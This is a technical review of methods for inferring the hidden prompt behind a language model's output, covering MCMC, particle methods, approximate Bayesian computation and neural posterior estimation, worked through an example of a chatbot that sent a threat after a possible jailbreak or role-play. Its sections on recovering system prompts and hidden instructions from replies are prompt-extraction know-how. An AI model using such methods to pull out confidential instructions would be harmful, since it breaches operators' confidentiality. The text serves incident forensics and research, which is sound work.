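Suppose the answer is "Roger Federer", the current question is "who has the most wimbledon doubles titles" and the proposed edit replaces "doubles" with "singles". The forward model suggests the new word from the words to its left. Treat each word as one token, and take these invented probabilities:

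| | "doubles" | "singles" | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word, given the words before it | 0.10 | 0.20 | 2 |
| "titles", given everything before it | 0.50 | 0.60 | 1.2 |
| The answer, given the whole question | 0.02 | 0.30 | 15 |

The first two rows give the ratio of the priors, 2 × 1.2 = 2.4. Multiplying by the likelihood ratio of 15 makes the new question 36 times as probable as the old one. But the model proposes "singles" twice as often as "doubles", so the rule halves the ratio to 18. That is more than 1, so the chain always accepts the edit. It would accept the reverse edit, from "singles" to "doubles", with probability 1/18.

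In the long run, the chain spends 36 times as long on the "singles" question as on the "doubles" question, which equals their posterior ratio. Without the correction, it would spend 72 times as long, because "singles" comes up more often as a suggestion than "doubles" does.

### What the 329 wins measure

The test used 371 pairs of short factual questions and answers from NQ-Open. Nando Tezoh and colleagues compared BayesPrompt with GCG, with GCG-Reg (the version that includes the prior) and with GD-PEZ, which adjusts continuous vectors and rounds them to the nearest tokens. A language model judged which of the four resulting questions would most naturally elicit the answer. BayesPrompt won 329 times, GD-PEZ 23 times, GCG 13 times and GCG-Reg 6 times. BayesPrompt's questions had grammar scores close to 0.9 or above, while most of the others scored around 0.4 to 0.5.

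This comparison gave BayesPrompt an advantage because it started from a fluent draft, while the other three methods started from random tokens. The judge also had instructions to consider naturalness and non-English characters, so almost any readable question would beat a string of code fragments and stray Cyrillic. The judge never compared BayesPrompt's final questions with the reverse model's first drafts, so we can't tell from the wins how much the MCMC steps added.

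The recovered questions are less impressive. For "when did texas become a part of the us", BayesPrompt returned "when did the t book first be around". For a question about when Michigan last beat Ohio State in Columbus, it returned one about an episode of *Friends*. The Wimbledon question came back as "who won the world's best men's player award in 2018 tennis wikipedia page", which has the right sport and player.

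No method could have recovered every original question, because two of them, one about the 2018 French Grand Prix and one about the youngest Formula 1 champion, had the same answer, Sebastian Vettel. The posterior depends only on the answer, so it is identical in both cases and can't show which question someone asked. The best possible result is a list of questions with sensible probabilities.

BayesPrompt could in principle supply such a list, which the paper describes as an important advantage over the other methods. But the experiment kept only the last question from each chain, and a single draw can't show that one explanation has a probability of 60% and another 20%. Calibration also needs a separate test, because fluency and plausibility don't measure it.

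It is also unclear whether the chains ran long enough. They accepted only about 2% of proposed edits, so a thousand steps would make about 20 changes. Nando Tezoh and colleagues take the low rate to mean that the chains began in a region of high probability, where most edits lower the probability, but a chain stuck near a mediocre draft would produce the same rate.

Their main evidence of convergence is that two versions of the sampler, one with forward and one with reverse proposals, reached about the same average log π. But both versions started from the reverse model's drafts and could have stayed near them. Du, Amini and colleagues (2023), in *Principled Gradient-based Markov Chain Monte Carlo for Text Generation*, define mixing time as the number of steps a chain needs to get close to its target distribution from any starting point. A stronger check would be to start several chains from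 very different questions with the same answer, such as one about tennis records and one about Swiss celebrities, and see whether they end up with the same mix of questions.

### Moving between distant prompts

This kind of sampling is difficult for prompts because good ones can be far apart. Getting from one sensible question to another may require several edits, and the halfway versions are usually nonsense, which the chain almost always rejects. Choosing new tokens at random is even worse. Du and colleagues note that this method's acceptance rate over text is close to zero.

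Gradients can suggest better edits, but it is easy to get the mathematics wrong. Several earlier samplers moved through a continuous space and then converted the result back into tokens. Du and colleagues showed that these samplers settle on the wrong distribution however long they run. In a toy model with two tokens, small enough to calculate every probability exactly, the popular sampler MuCoLa stopped improving while its distribution still differed visibly from the true one.

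Their own samplers choose among real tokens and apply the Metropolis-Hastings correction. In a test that asked for reviews of particular types of restaurant, the best of these samplers succeeded 99% of the time, compared with 58% for MuCoLa, and produced much more fluent text. The correction matters even more to an investigator than to someone who just wants good reviews, because the investigator's main aim is to get the probabilities right.

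*BayesPO* (Zhou and Ou, 2026) adapts one of these samplers to prompts, to infer an instruction from a few example inputs and outputs. It defines the energy of a prompt x as U(x) = −log p(x) − log p(y|x), where y stands for all the example outputs, so a prompt with low energy has a high posterior probability. At each position, the gradient gives a rough estimate of how much each token in the vocabulary would change the energy. The sampler is more likely to propose tokens that lower the energy and whose vectors are close to the current token's, and it then accepts or rejects the edit by the usual rule.

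Gradients only help with nearby moves, so BayesPO also uses parallel tempering. It runs several chains at once and divides the energy by a different temperature in each. If an edit raises the energy by 10 nats, a chain at temperature 1 accepts it about once in 22,000 attempts and a chain at temperature 2 about once in 150, ignoring the proposal correction. The chain at temperature 2 can therefore cross regions of nonsensical text that the chain at temperature 1 rarely crosses.

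Chains at neighboring temperatures occasionally try to swap prompts. For chains i and j, the probability of a swap is

min(1, exp[(1/Tᵢ − 1/Tⱼ)(Uᵢ − Uⱼ)])

If the cold chain (temperature 1) has a prompt with an energy of 30 and the hot chain (temperature 2) has one with an energy of 26, the chains always swap prompts. If the hot chain's prompt has an energy of 34 instead, they swap 14% of the time. This rule keeps the cold chain's long-run distribution correct, and only that chain's prompts count as samples from the posterior.

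An experiment with a poem by Li Bai shows the benefit of running several chains at different temperatures. Zhou and Ou gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct an introduction and the poem's last line, and used the sampler to fill in the line between them. The starting guess was the poem's famous first line, about moonlight before the bed. A single chain never moved away from that guess, but with nine chains at temperatures from 1 to 2, the sampler found the correct third line, in which the poet looks up at the moon. The test is useful because the right answer is known, though that answer is only six tokens long.

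The main experiment covered 24 simple tasks, such as translating words or finding the second letter of a word. BayesPO started from prompts that another automatic method had written and raised average accuracy from 60.04% to 63.23%. Accuracy rose on 13 tasks and fell on 9. The second-letter task, where accuracy rose from 10% to 63%, accounts for more than two-thirds of the net gain.

Prompts with lower energy were not always better. In a task about picking out members of a category, the energy fell from 324 to 147 while accuracy fell from 81% to 49%. The posterior was based on only six examples, and the sampler found an instruction that fit those six but did not generalize well.

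Even a successful prompt can be misleading as an explanation. On a task of choosing the larger of two animals, BayesPO's prompt asks for the more significant of two numbers, yet accuracy rose from 51% to 66%. An investigator who took that prompt as the original instruction would be wrong, even though it is fluent and effective. Like BayesPrompt, BayesPO reports only one prompt (for BayesPO, the one with the lowest energy), so its results include no probabilities for rival explanations.

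The computation required grows quickly with prompt length. Each task used 1,000 rounds and eight chains on prompts that were mostly 20 tokens long, or about 160,000 attempted edits. A system prompt of 1,000 tokens would need 8 million edits at the same settings, and each would be slower because the text is longer. BayesPO also fixes the prompt's length in advance, which an investigator usually can't do.

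### Keeping several explanations at once

Particle methods take a different approach and keep a whole set of hypotheses, each with a weight. Zhang, Lian and Li (2026), in *Verbalized Particle Posterior*, apply this to rules written in plain language. In one task, Llama-3-70B sees lists of four integers, each labeled 0 or 1, and has to work out the rule behind the labels. (The label is 1 if the sum is even.)

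A language model first writes ten hypotheses based on some examples. The method tests each hypothesis on recent examples and gives more weight to those that predict the labels well. When a few hypotheses hold most of the weight, it copies them and drops the weak ones. The language model then rewrites every hypothesis, making small changes to the better half and larger changes to the rest. The final prediction is a weighted vote of the hypotheses.

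Each correct prediction multiplies a hypothesis's likelihood by 0.95 and each error by 0.05. If one rule gets all 40 recent examples right and another gets 36, the first is 19⁴, or about 130,000, times as likely. Applying that ratio immediately would eliminate the second rule before anyone could improve it. The method therefore divides the log-likelihoods by 10 early in the run, which shrinks the ratio to about 3 to 1, and then gradually restores the full ratio.

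On the even-sum task, the weighted set reached 100% accuracy in all three runs. An unweighted vote among five independently trained hypotheses averaged 67.2%, even though at least one of the five was always perfect, because the wrong hypotheses outvoted the right ones. The comparison slightly favors the particle method, which used ten hypotheses and took around three times as long. Still, it illustrates why an investigator should weigh explanations by the evidence for them and not by how often a language model generates them.

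In the run that Zhang and colleagues describe in detail, the final ten hypotheses included four wordings of the correct rule, all with the same likelihood. The data were enough to identify the rule's meaning but not its wording. However, the labels in this run came from a known mathematical rule, so there was no prompt to recover.

The weights aren't exact posterior probabilities either. The method leaves out the prior probability of a hypothesis and the probability that the language model would propose it, because it can't calculate either one. These two terms would cancel if every proposal were a fresh draw from the prior, but the current hypothesis and its mistakes influence what the language model proposes. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a simpler version, based on Metropolis-Hastings, only approximates the posterior for this reason.

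They also score hypotheses by counting errors and never use token probabilities. This makes the method suitable for closed models, but it loses the precision that was the reason for using the model's own probabilities.

### What the calculation requires

A likelihood is exact only for the model that computed it. Companies update their models, and an outsider may have to use a similar open model as a stand-in. Small errors then accumulate over a long reply. If the stand-in favors the wrong prompt by 0.05 nats per token, the error over a 400-token reply is 20 nats, or odds of almost 500 million to 1 in favor of the wrong answer. Longer replies normally make a result more reliable, but with the wrong weights they can increase confidence in the wrong prompt. Sampling settings also matter, because cutting off improbable tokens changes the probabilities of all the others.

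The investigator also needs the exact output, including any parts that users never saw. Many current models write a hidden chain of reasoning before they answer. Let z be that reasoning. The likelihood of the visible answer is

p(y|x) = Σ p(z|x) p(y|x, z)

with a sum over every chain of reasoning the model could have written. If the company kept the reasoning, a single pass is enough. If not, the sum is as intractable as the sum over prompts, and the investigator has to estimate it by running the model. The same goes for a type of behavior, such as making a threat.

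BayesPrompt and BayesPO both use a language model's probability for the prompt as the prior. This probability measures how natural the prompt is as text, which can differ greatly from how often people send it to a particular chatbot. At 3 nats per token, a ten-token question has a log prior of about −30 and a 1,000-token system prompt about −3,000. A sampler with this prior would nearly always explain a reply with a short question alone, although most commercial chatbots have a long system prompt. An investigator who knows this has to build it into the prior, for instance by fixing the known parts of the prompt and sampling only the rest.

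A prior based on real traffic would be better, but usually only the company has the data. Others can repeat the calculation with several reasonable priors and check whether the conclusion holds. It often does if the reply is long and the weights are right, because a gap like the one between the original prompts and GPT-4's paraphrases outweighs even a large error in the prior. With an answer as short as "Sebastian Vettel", the choice of prior would largely determine the result.

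## Simulating and comparing: approximate Bayesian computation over prompts

Metropolis-Hastings needs a likelihood for every candidate prompt, and investigators often can't compute one, for example when a closed model's interface returns only text. Researchers sometimes ask such a model to state its probabilities. In *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026), where language models answer questions in a game of Twenty Questions, the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" come from token probabilities for non-reasoning models, but reasoning models have to write them out as decimals. A written probability is generated text, and it may differ from how often the model answers "Yes".

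When a judge decides whether a reply counts as the behavior, such as making a threat, even someone with the model's weights cannot compute the likelihood, because nobody can list every reply that the judge would count.

AI agents add another difficulty, because part of what happens comes from outside the model. If an agent takes actions a₁, a₂, … and its tools return results o₁, o₂, …, the probability of the whole episode is

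p(a, o|x) = Π p(aₜ|x, history) p(oₜ|history, aₜ)

The second factor describes websites, databases and other people's software, and nobody has a formula for it. The investigator doesn't need one if the logs contain every tool result, because the factor is the same for all candidate prompts and cancels when the investigator compares them. If some results are missing, the investigator has to sum over everything the tools might have returned.

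In all three cases an investigator can still run the system or a replica of it. Approximate Bayesian computation (ABC), which biologists began using in the 1990s, requires nothing else from the model.

### Keeping the prompts that reproduce the behavior

The simplest version, rejection ABC, repeats four steps:

1. Draw a prompt x from the prior.
2. Run the target model on x to get a simulated reply y′.
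3. Reduce the simulated and observed replies to summary statistics, S(y′) and S(y), and measure the distance d between them. (A summary statistic is a short numerical description of a reply.)
4. Keep x if the distance is no larger than a chosen tolerance, ε. Otherwise discard it.

The prompts that remain are draws from

p_ε(x|y) ∝ p(x) Pr[d(S(y′), S(y)) ≤ ε | x]

The second factor replaces the likelihood, which the investigator never has to calculate. Sisson, Fan and Beaumont (2018), in *Overview of Approximate Bayesian Computation*, explain why this works when the data are discrete and the match has to be exact. Each run matches the observation with probability equal to the likelihood, so a prompt that is twice as likely to produce the observation is kept twice as often.

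As the tolerance shrinks to zero, the result approaches p(x|S(y)), the posterior given the summary statistics. This equals the full posterior, p(x|y), only if the statistics keep all the information the reply contains about the prompt. With a very large tolerance, the method accepts every prompt and the result is the prior.

In the example of the chatbot that sent a threat, the only statistic is whether the reply contains a threat, and the tolerance is zero. With 100,000 simulations, the expected numbers are:

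| Prompt type | Prompts drawn | Prompts kept | Share of those kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary request | 90,000 | 90 | 8% |
| Villain role-play | 9,000 | 450 | 39% |
| Jailbreak | 1,000 | 600 | 53% |
| Total | 100,000 | 1,140 | 100% |

The shares match the posterior from Bayes' rule. With 1,140 acceptances, the jailbreak share has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points. With 1,000 simulations, the investigator would expect only 11 acceptances and a standard error of 15 points, too imprecise to tell whether a jailbreak or a role-play was the more likely cause. Threats are common in this example. If the chatbot made only one threat per million conversations, the investigator would need about 100 million runs to get 100 acceptances.

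With a short list of candidate prompts, it is better to run each one many times and estimate directly how often it produces the observed behavior. *Full Bayesian Reinforcement Learning via LF-IBIS* (2026) points out that rejection ABC simulates each candidate only once, which gives a very crude estimate of its likelihood. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) chooses which prompt to run next based on how uncertain each prompt's rate still is, which took fewer runs than dividing them evenly among the prompts.

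### What a looser tolerance does

Sisson and colleagues demonstrate the effect of the tolerance with a problem from metallurgy, where the aim is to infer the density of tiny particles in a block of steel from the 112 visible in one slice. When they accepted only simulations with exactly 112 particles, the result matched the true posterior, but they could keep only 0.5% of 5 million simulations. Allowing a difference of up to 10 particles raised the acceptance rate to 10.5%, and allowing 20 raised it to 20.5%, but the posterior became visibly too wide.

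They also show that the looser version computes an average of the posteriors for the observations that count as close, weighted by how often each occurs. This can badly mislead an investigator if the other close observations are more common than the real one. Suppose an investigator in the chatbot example counts insults as well as threats to get more acceptances. Suppose also that ordinary requests produce an insult without a threat 1% of the time, and that role-play and jailbreaks each do so 30% of the time. Acceptances rise from 1.1% to 5.0% of runs, but the probability of a jailbreak falls from 53% to 18%, and role-play becomes the leading explanation at about 62%. Most of the accepted runs now contain insults without threats, so the result mostly reflects what causes insults, even though the chatbot actually made a threat.

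Some users of ABC keep a fixed fraction of runs, such as the closest 1%, instead of choosing a tolerance. *Learning the distance for ABC and localized neural posterior estimation* (Wang and Nott, 2026) describes both versions. Keeping a fixed fraction guarantees some accepted prompts even when none of the simulated replies resembles the observed one, so an investigator who does this should report how close the accepted replies were.

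### Turning a reply into a few numbers

Exact matches between simulated and observed replies are too rare to be useful, except under greedy decoding. At an average surprisal of one nat per token, a 50-token reply has a probability of about 2 × 10⁻²² even under the true prompt. The investigator therefore has to compare less specific features of the replies, and any choice of features ignores part of the reply.

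| What the investigator compares | What the comparison ignores |
|---|---|
| A judge's label, such as "threat" | Topic, wording and style |
| The words two replies have in common | Word order, so "the dog bit the man" matches "the man bit the dog" |
| Tokens at the same position | Passages that match but start one word later |
| Embeddings, lists of numbers that represent meaning | Much of the exact wording |
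| How often an agent chooses each tool | What it did with the tool, and in what order |

Researchers have tested some of these comparisons on a related problem, checking whether a company serves the model it advertises. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) counts the positions at which two replies have the same token. This simple measure was good at detecting compressed, watermarked or fine-tuned models. That sensitivity can be a drawback for an investigator trying to identify the prompt. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that two copies of the same model could look far apart on this measure because they ran on different software. The investigator should therefore run the simulations through the same service as the original reply, if possible.

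Both works compare sets of replies, using a quantity called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). Let k(y, z) measure how similar two replies are. If y and y′ come from one set and z and z′ from the other, then

MMD² = E[k(y, y′)] + E[k(z, z′)] − 2E[k(y, z)]

The MMD is large when replies resemble others in their own set more than they resemble those in the other set. *AgentProv* (2026) applies it to agents by setting k to 1 when two runs choose the same tool in the same situation and to 0 otherwise. MMD² then reduces to the sum of the squared differences in how often each tool is chosen. If an agent searches 70% of the time, sends email 20% and deletes files 10% under one prompt, and the figures are 50%, 30% and 20% under another, MMD² is 0.2² + 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.06. To use this in ABC, an investigator needs many observations from the same hidden prompt, since a single incident doesn't reveal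 frequencies.

Ignoring part of the reply can change which explanation looks best. For two prompts xᵢ and xⱼ,

p(xᵢ|y) / p(xⱼ|y) = [p(xᵢ|S) / p(xⱼ|S)] × [p(y|S, xᵢ) / p(y|S, xⱼ)]

ABC estimates the first ratio on the right and omits the second. Suppose the threat was in pirate slang, which appears in one in ten threats from role-play and one in a thousand threats from jailbreaks. The judge's label alone favors a jailbreak by 4 to 3, but taking the slang into account makes role-play 75 times as likely as a jailbreak. Grazian (2024) warns in *Approximate Bayesian Computation with Statistical Distances for Model Selection* that the omitted ratio has no upper limit and that shrinking the tolerance doesn't correct for it. The 4 to 3 result is still right for the narrower question of what caused a threat of some kind.

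### Why more statistics are expensive

The investigator could add statistics for pirate slang, length, topic and tone, but a simulated reply would then have to match on all of them at once. *The Rate of Convergence for Approximate Bayesian Computation* (Barber, Voss and Webster, 2013) proves that the computation needed for each accepted sample grows like ε⁻ᑫ as the tolerance ε shrinks, where q is the number of statistics compared. Halving the tolerance doubles the computation with one statistic and multiplies it by about 1,000 with ten. If a reply has a 10% chance of being close enough on each of ten independent statistics, only one run in ten billion matches on all of them.

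*Asymptotic Properties of Approximate Bayesian Computation* (2016) gives a more favorable result for large datasets. If the tolerance shrinks in step with the noise in the statistics, the acceptance rate depends on the number of unknown quantities rather than the number of statistics. This might apply to thousands of replies from one hidden prompt, but an investigator with a single reply can't rely on it.

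### Tightening the tolerance in stages

Rejection ABC also wastes most of its runs on prompts that have little chance of producing the behavior. Sequential Monte Carlo ABC (ABC-SMC) begins with a loose tolerance and uses the prompts it accepts to find better ones. *Simulation-free approximate Bayesian computation for stochastic reaction networks* (2026) gives a standard version for chemical models. Applied to prompts, it works like this:

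1. Choose a series of falling tolerances.
2. Run rejection ABC at the loosest tolerance until N prompts have passed, and give each a weight of 1.
3. Pick one of these prompts at random in proportion to its weight, change it a little, and run the model on the new version. Keep the new version if the reply is within the next tolerance. Repeat until N new prompts have passed.
4. Give each new prompt a weight, then go back to step 3 with a tighter tolerance.

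The weight of a new prompt x is

w(x) = p(x) / Σⱼ wⱼ K(x|xⱼ)

where K(x|xⱼ) is the probability of turning the old prompt xⱼ into x, and the sum covers all N old prompts. The division does the same job as the proposal correction in Metropolis-Hastings: it gives less weight to prompts that are easy to reach.

Another option is to run a Metropolis-Hastings chain with simulations in place of likelihoods. According to *A multifidelity approximate Bayesian computation with pre-filtering* (2026), such chains tend to get trapped in one region when the tolerance is small, and ABC-SMC reduces this problem by lowering the tolerance in stages.

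### ABC-SMC with prompts made of numbers

In *Reliable Gradient-free and Likelihood-free Prompt Tuning*, Shen, Ghosh and colleagues (2023) used ABC-SMC to search for prompts that would make a language model good at a task. They assumed access only to the labels the model chose, not their probabilities. The model was RoBERTa-large, which fills in blanks in a text. To classify a film review, for example, the model was given the review followed by "It was" and a blank, and the researchers checked whether it filled the blank with a word such as "great" or "bad".

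Each prompt consisted of 50 vectors of 1,024 numbers instead of words, and the vectors were placed where the model's token embeddings normally go. To make the search manageable, Shen and colleagues generated all 51,200 numbers from a list of 500 through a fixed random projection, and put a Gaussian prior on those 500. The distance was the error rate on a training set with 16 examples per class. The tolerance began at the error rate of a random prompt and fell by one misclassified example per round. The method kept 100 prompts in each round.

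Plain rejection ABC was ineffective in their preliminary experiments. ABC-SMC worked much better, as these averages over seven datasets show. A calibration error of zero means that stated confidence matches actual accuracy.

| Method | What it needs from the model | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining the whole model | Weights and gradients | 78.9% | not reported |
| Several optimized prompts combined | Logits | 74.4% | 0.067 |
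| One optimized prompt (BBT) | Logits | 72.9% | 0.074 |
| ABC-SMC | Labels only | 70.1% | 0.217 |
| Neural posterior estimation | Labels only | 66.0% | 0.257 |

ABC-SMC came within three points of BBT on average accuracy without using any logits. On the DBPedia dataset, however, it scored 57% compared with BBT's 77%. On another model, BERT-large, it scored 66% on film reviews, compared with 75% for BBT.

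The calibration results matter more for an investigator, and they are poor. On RTE, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, ABC-SMC was right 53% of the time and had a calibration error of 0.458, which implies an average confidence of about 99%. The 100 prompts almost always agreed with each other but did little better than chance. Shen and colleagues suggest that more samples might narrow the calibration gap, but that seems unlikely to help much on RTE if the extra prompts also agree.

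The weights also failed because, in many runs, a few prompts received nearly all the weight, so a single prompt effectively stood in for the whole posterior. This problem is common in high dimensions. With 500 numbers, the log of a Gaussian density typically varies by about 16 nats between draws, which means the density itself varies by a factor of several million. Shen and colleagues avoided the problem by giving every prompt the same weight, which raised average accuracy from 68.7% to 70.1% and cut the calibration error from 0.268 to 0.217. But equal weights also remove the correction that makes ABC-SMC approximate the posterior. They acknowledge that they couldn't check the approximation directly, because the true posterior is unknown.

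For readable prompts, the most useful finding is that lowering the tolerance in stages can succeed where plain rejection fails, even when the model returns only labels. The method's way of moving between prompts doesn't carry over, because a small change to a vector usually has a small effect, but text has no equivalent of adding a little noise to every word. The prior doesn't carry over either, because a bell curve over 500 numbers doesn't describe what people type. People also can't enter such vectors through an ordinary chat window. The distance could take many values because each prompt was tested on at least 32 examples, whereas an incident may provide only one output.

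Finally, the labels came from the datasets, so there was no hidden prompt to recover. Even a perfect posterior would have described only which prompts would work.

### Reverse Prompt Engineering

Li and Klabjan (2025), in *Reverse Prompt Engineering*, did try to recover hidden prompts, and readable ones. Their method needs five replies to the same prompt and no training. It uses a language model, GPT-3.5 in their experiments, in these steps:

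1. Show the language model the five replies and ask for five prompts that could have produced them.
2. Run the target model once on each candidate.
3. Score each candidate by how many words its reply shares with the five observed replies (a measure called ROUGE-1).
4. Have the language model describe how each candidate's reply differs from the observed ones and rewrite the candidate accordingly.
5. Run and score the five rewritten prompts, then keep the best five of the ten.

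After five rounds of the last two steps, the method returns the candidate with the highest score. A candidate's score is halfway between the average and the maximum overlap of its reply with the five observed replies. If the overlaps are 0.30, 0.32, 0.35, 0.40 and 0.63, the average is 0.40 and the score is about 0.52. Li and Klabjan include the maximum because a good prompt may produce a reply that closely matches one of the observed replies but not the others. Using only the average or only the maximum gave worse results.

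Five replies make it easier to tell which details came from the prompt and which happened to appear in one reply. Given one reply about start-up ideas, GPT-3.5 guessed a prompt that mentioned customer service and data analytics, which were in the reply but not the original prompt. Given five replies, it left them out.

Recovering a prompt took 230 queries. On a test set of 100 prompts from five datasets, the embeddings of the recovered and original prompts had an average cosine similarity of 80.1% for replies from GPT-3.5 and 78.6% for replies from Llama 2. Scores were 7.1% and 3.6% lower on a set of complex role instructions. Across the test sets, the method beat output2prompt, a trained inverter, by 9.5% on GPT-3.5 and 5.1% on Llama 2. These scores measure closeness in meaning, and even unrelated texts can score well above zero, so 80% doesn't mean the method recovered four-fifths of the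 prompt. The method had particular trouble with an instruction to answer only in ASCII drawings, where all five replies were identical and contained no words.

Like ABC, the method proposes prompts, simulates replies and compares them with the observed ones. But it looks for a single best guess and has no explicit prior. It also runs each candidate only once, so chance affects which ones survive. A candidate with a score of 0.52 is not 52% likely to be the original, and is not necessarily more likely than one with a score of 0.48. *PTP*, the inverter that writes prompts backwards, also defines success in a way that resembles ABC. Any prompt counts as a solution if the target model's replies to it are within a tolerance of the observed reply. This defines a set of possible prompts but does not assign them probabilities.

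### Learning what to compare

Since so much depends on the distance, several researchers have tried to learn it from simulations. Wang and Nott use a weighted distance between summary statistics and choose the weights that best forecast data held back from the fit. This reduces the influence of irrelevant statistics and of those that the simulator can't reproduce even with the right parameters. Reply length could be one that the simulator can't reproduce if the company had updated the chatbot since the incident and the new version wrote longer replies. A fixed distance might then reject the true prompt because of the length, whereas a learned one could give length less weight. However, Wang and Nott tested their method on time series, so its value for text is unknown.

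Another approach is to learn the summary statistics. Nareklishvili, Polson and Sokolov (2024), in *Generative Modeling*, cite a proof that the posterior mean is the best summary for minimizing squared error. When the unknown is one of three prompt types, that mean consists of the three posterior probabilities. An investigator could therefore simulate replies to all three types, train a classifier to predict the type from the reply, and use its output probabilities as the summary. Two of the probabilities would be enough, because they determine the third. The investigator would not have to specify pirate slang as a feature, because a good classifier would learn to use it from the simulated replies. Grazian cautions that classifiers can be poorly calibrated when different causes produce similar data, as different prompts often do.

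Random forests, which average many decision trees, don't require choosing a distance or a tolerance. *Approximate Bayesian Computation sequential Monte Carlo via random forests* (Dinh, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) compared them with rejection ABC on a genetics problem whose true posterior had a known variance of 0.67. Rejection ABC gave a variance of 1.46 using the single best statistic, while a random forest gave 0.89 using that statistic and 31 much noisier ones. With all 32 statistics, rejection ABC would have discarded nearly every simulation unless someone had tuned the distance by hand. Investigators trying to infer a prompt would probably also have many noisy statistics.

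### Moving through readable text

No published study appears to have run ABC over readable prompts to explain a real incident. The main technical obstacle is step 3 of ABC-SMC, changing a prompt a little, because the method has to know how probable each change was. The same is true of a Metropolis-Hastings chain. With simulations in place of likelihoods, the probability of accepting a move from x to x′ is

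α = min(1, [p(x′) Q(x|x′)] / [p(x) Q(x′|x)]) if the simulated reply is within the tolerance, and 0 otherwise

In *ABC-Di*, Auzina and Tomczak (2020) developed moves for unknowns made up of yes-or-no values, such as which of ten diseases a patient has. Each move is as likely as its reverse, so Q cancels. One move flips the current candidate's values wherever two other candidates differ, and adds some random flips so that the chain can reach every combination. About 24% of these proposals were accepted, compared with 13% for random guesses, though the resulting posteriors were wider than the true one. Auzina and Tomczak note that any categorical variable can be rewritten as yes-or-no values. This is possible for text but wouldn't help, because a token from GPT-2's vocabulary takes 16 such values, and flipping one of them would usually turn a word into an unrelated one.

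Asking a language model to rewrite the prompt gives much more sensible proposals, but their probabilities are hard to obtain. Mishra-Sharma (2026) encountered this problem in *Program Synthesis for Simulation-Based Inference*, whose method closely resembles ABC-SMC over text. Claude Opus 4.6 writes eight simulation programs that might explain some scientific data, neural networks compare them using simulated data, and Claude then writes variations on the best ones. Mishra-Sharma describes this as an evolutionary search and not a rigorous sampler, because nobody can calculate how likely Claude was to write each variation. The final probabilities apply only to the programs in the last round. An investigator using such a method on prompts could therefore get a probability of 95% for a wrong prompt because the right one was missing from that round.

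*Direct Self-Evolving Optimization* (2026), which has a language model rewrite practice tasks, omits the same correction. The paper gives the factor an exact method would need, which is the ratio in the formula above with a language model's probabilities for p and Q.

The correction can be calculated with an open language model. In *Reasoning with Sampling*, each move cuts a text at a random position and has a model rewrite everything after the cut, so Q can be calculated in both directions from that model's token probabilities. If the same model also supplies the prior, the probability of the new ending appears in both p(x′) and Q(x′|x), and the probability of the old ending appears in both p(x) and Q(x|x′), so these terms cancel out of the formula. If the two prompts also have the same length, the chain accepts the new one whenever its simulated reply is within the tolerance. This calculation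 requires that the rewriting model not reason silently before it writes, because Q would then be a sum over all its possible reasoning.

The alternative is to draw many prompts independently and weight them. *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors* (2026) does this for short programs, by giving a language model the observed examples and sampling candidates whose probabilities can be computed. For prompts, the model would be given the threat and would suggest prompts that might have caused it. Each suggestion whose simulated reply matched would get a weight of p(x)/q(x), where q(x) is the probability that the model would suggest it.

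In the chatbot example, suppose 50% of the model's suggested prompts are jailbreaks, 40% are role-play and 10% are ordinary requests. From 10,000 suggestions, the investigator would expect 3,000 threats from jailbreaks, 200 from role-play and one from an ordinary request. Without weights, the estimated probability that a jailbreak was the cause would be 94%. The weights are 0.01/0.5 = 0.02 for jailbreaks, 0.09/0.4 = 0.225 for role-play and 0.9/0.1 = 9 for ordinary requests. The weighted totals are 60, 45 and 9, which give the correct posterior from a tenth as many runs as rejection ABC used. However, the total for ordinary requests depends on a single threat. If the runs happened to produce no threats from ordinary requests, their estimated probability would be zero, and if they produced three, it would be about 20%.

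## Training a model to infer prompts from outputs

ABC discards nearly all of its runs and needs a new set for each incident. Neural posterior estimation (NPE) instead trains a neural network on every run. The trained network takes any output of the target model and returns a probability distribution over the prompts that could have produced it. Statisticians call this amortized inference because the computation used for training is spread over all later cases.

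### Learning from swapped pairs

Boelts, Schröder and colleagues (2026), in *Mixed neural posterior estimation for simulators with discrete and continuous parameters*, describe the standard procedure for scientific simulators. For prompts, it would work like this:

1. Draw a prompt x from the prior.
2. Run the target model on x to get an output y.
3. Repeat the first two steps to collect many pairs, then swap each pair so that y is the question and x is the answer.
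4. Train a network q(x|y) on the swapped pairs by minimizing the average of −log q(x|y), which is low when the network gives the true prompt a high probability.

The investigator doesn't have to choose a tolerance, and the network can learn from the pairs which features of an output matter.

In the chatbot example, 10,000 runs produce about 9 threats from ordinary requests, 45 from role-play and 60 from jailbreaks. Suppose the network sees only that a reply was a threat, and has to give probabilities q₁, q₂ and q₃ to the three types of prompt. Its total loss on these runs is

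−9 log q₁ − 45 log q₂ − 60 log q₃

This is smallest when the probabilities equal the shares, which are 8%, 39% and 53%. Those are the posterior probabilities from Bayes' rule, found without calculating a likelihood.

The same is true for any set of prompts and outputs. The average loss is

L(q) = Σ p(x, y) [−log q(x|y)]

where the sum covers every possible pair. Since p(x, y) = p(y) p(x|y), adding and subtracting log p(x|y) splits the loss into two parts:

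L(q) = Σ p(y) H[p(x|y)] + Σ p(y) KL[p(x|y) ‖ q(x|y)]

Both sums run over outputs. H is the entropy of the posterior, the uncertainty about the prompt that remains once the output is known. It doesn't depend on the network, so training can't change it. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when q(x|y) equals p(x|y) for every prompt. The loss is therefore lowest when the network gives the true posterior for every output that can occur.

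This assumes that the network is flexible enough to represent the posterior, that there are enough pairs, and that training finds the minimum. The loss is also an average over outputs, so rare outputs have little influence on it. Suppose a network was perfect except that it gave each type of prompt a probability of one third whenever the output was a threat. That would be a serious error for an investigator (a divergence of 0.19 nats), but threats make up only 1.1% of outputs, so the average loss would rise by 0.002 nats.

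One remedy is to run the target model many more times and train only on the pairs whose output contains a threat. Selecting pairs by output leaves p(x|y) unchanged for the outputs that remain, whereas selecting them by prompt changes it by altering the prior.

### The training prompts are the prior

The p(x) in this derivation is whatever distribution the training prompts came from. If someone trained the network on equal numbers of ordinary requests, role-play and jailbreaks, it would learn to give jailbreaks a probability of 92% after a threat, instead of 53%. Anyone who knows both distributions can correct this without retraining:

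p_new(x|y) ∝ p_old(x|y) × p_new(x) / p_old(x)

The correction takes a minute for three types of prompt. It is much harder for free text because the training prompts usually come from a large internet collection, and nobody knows how probable each one was.

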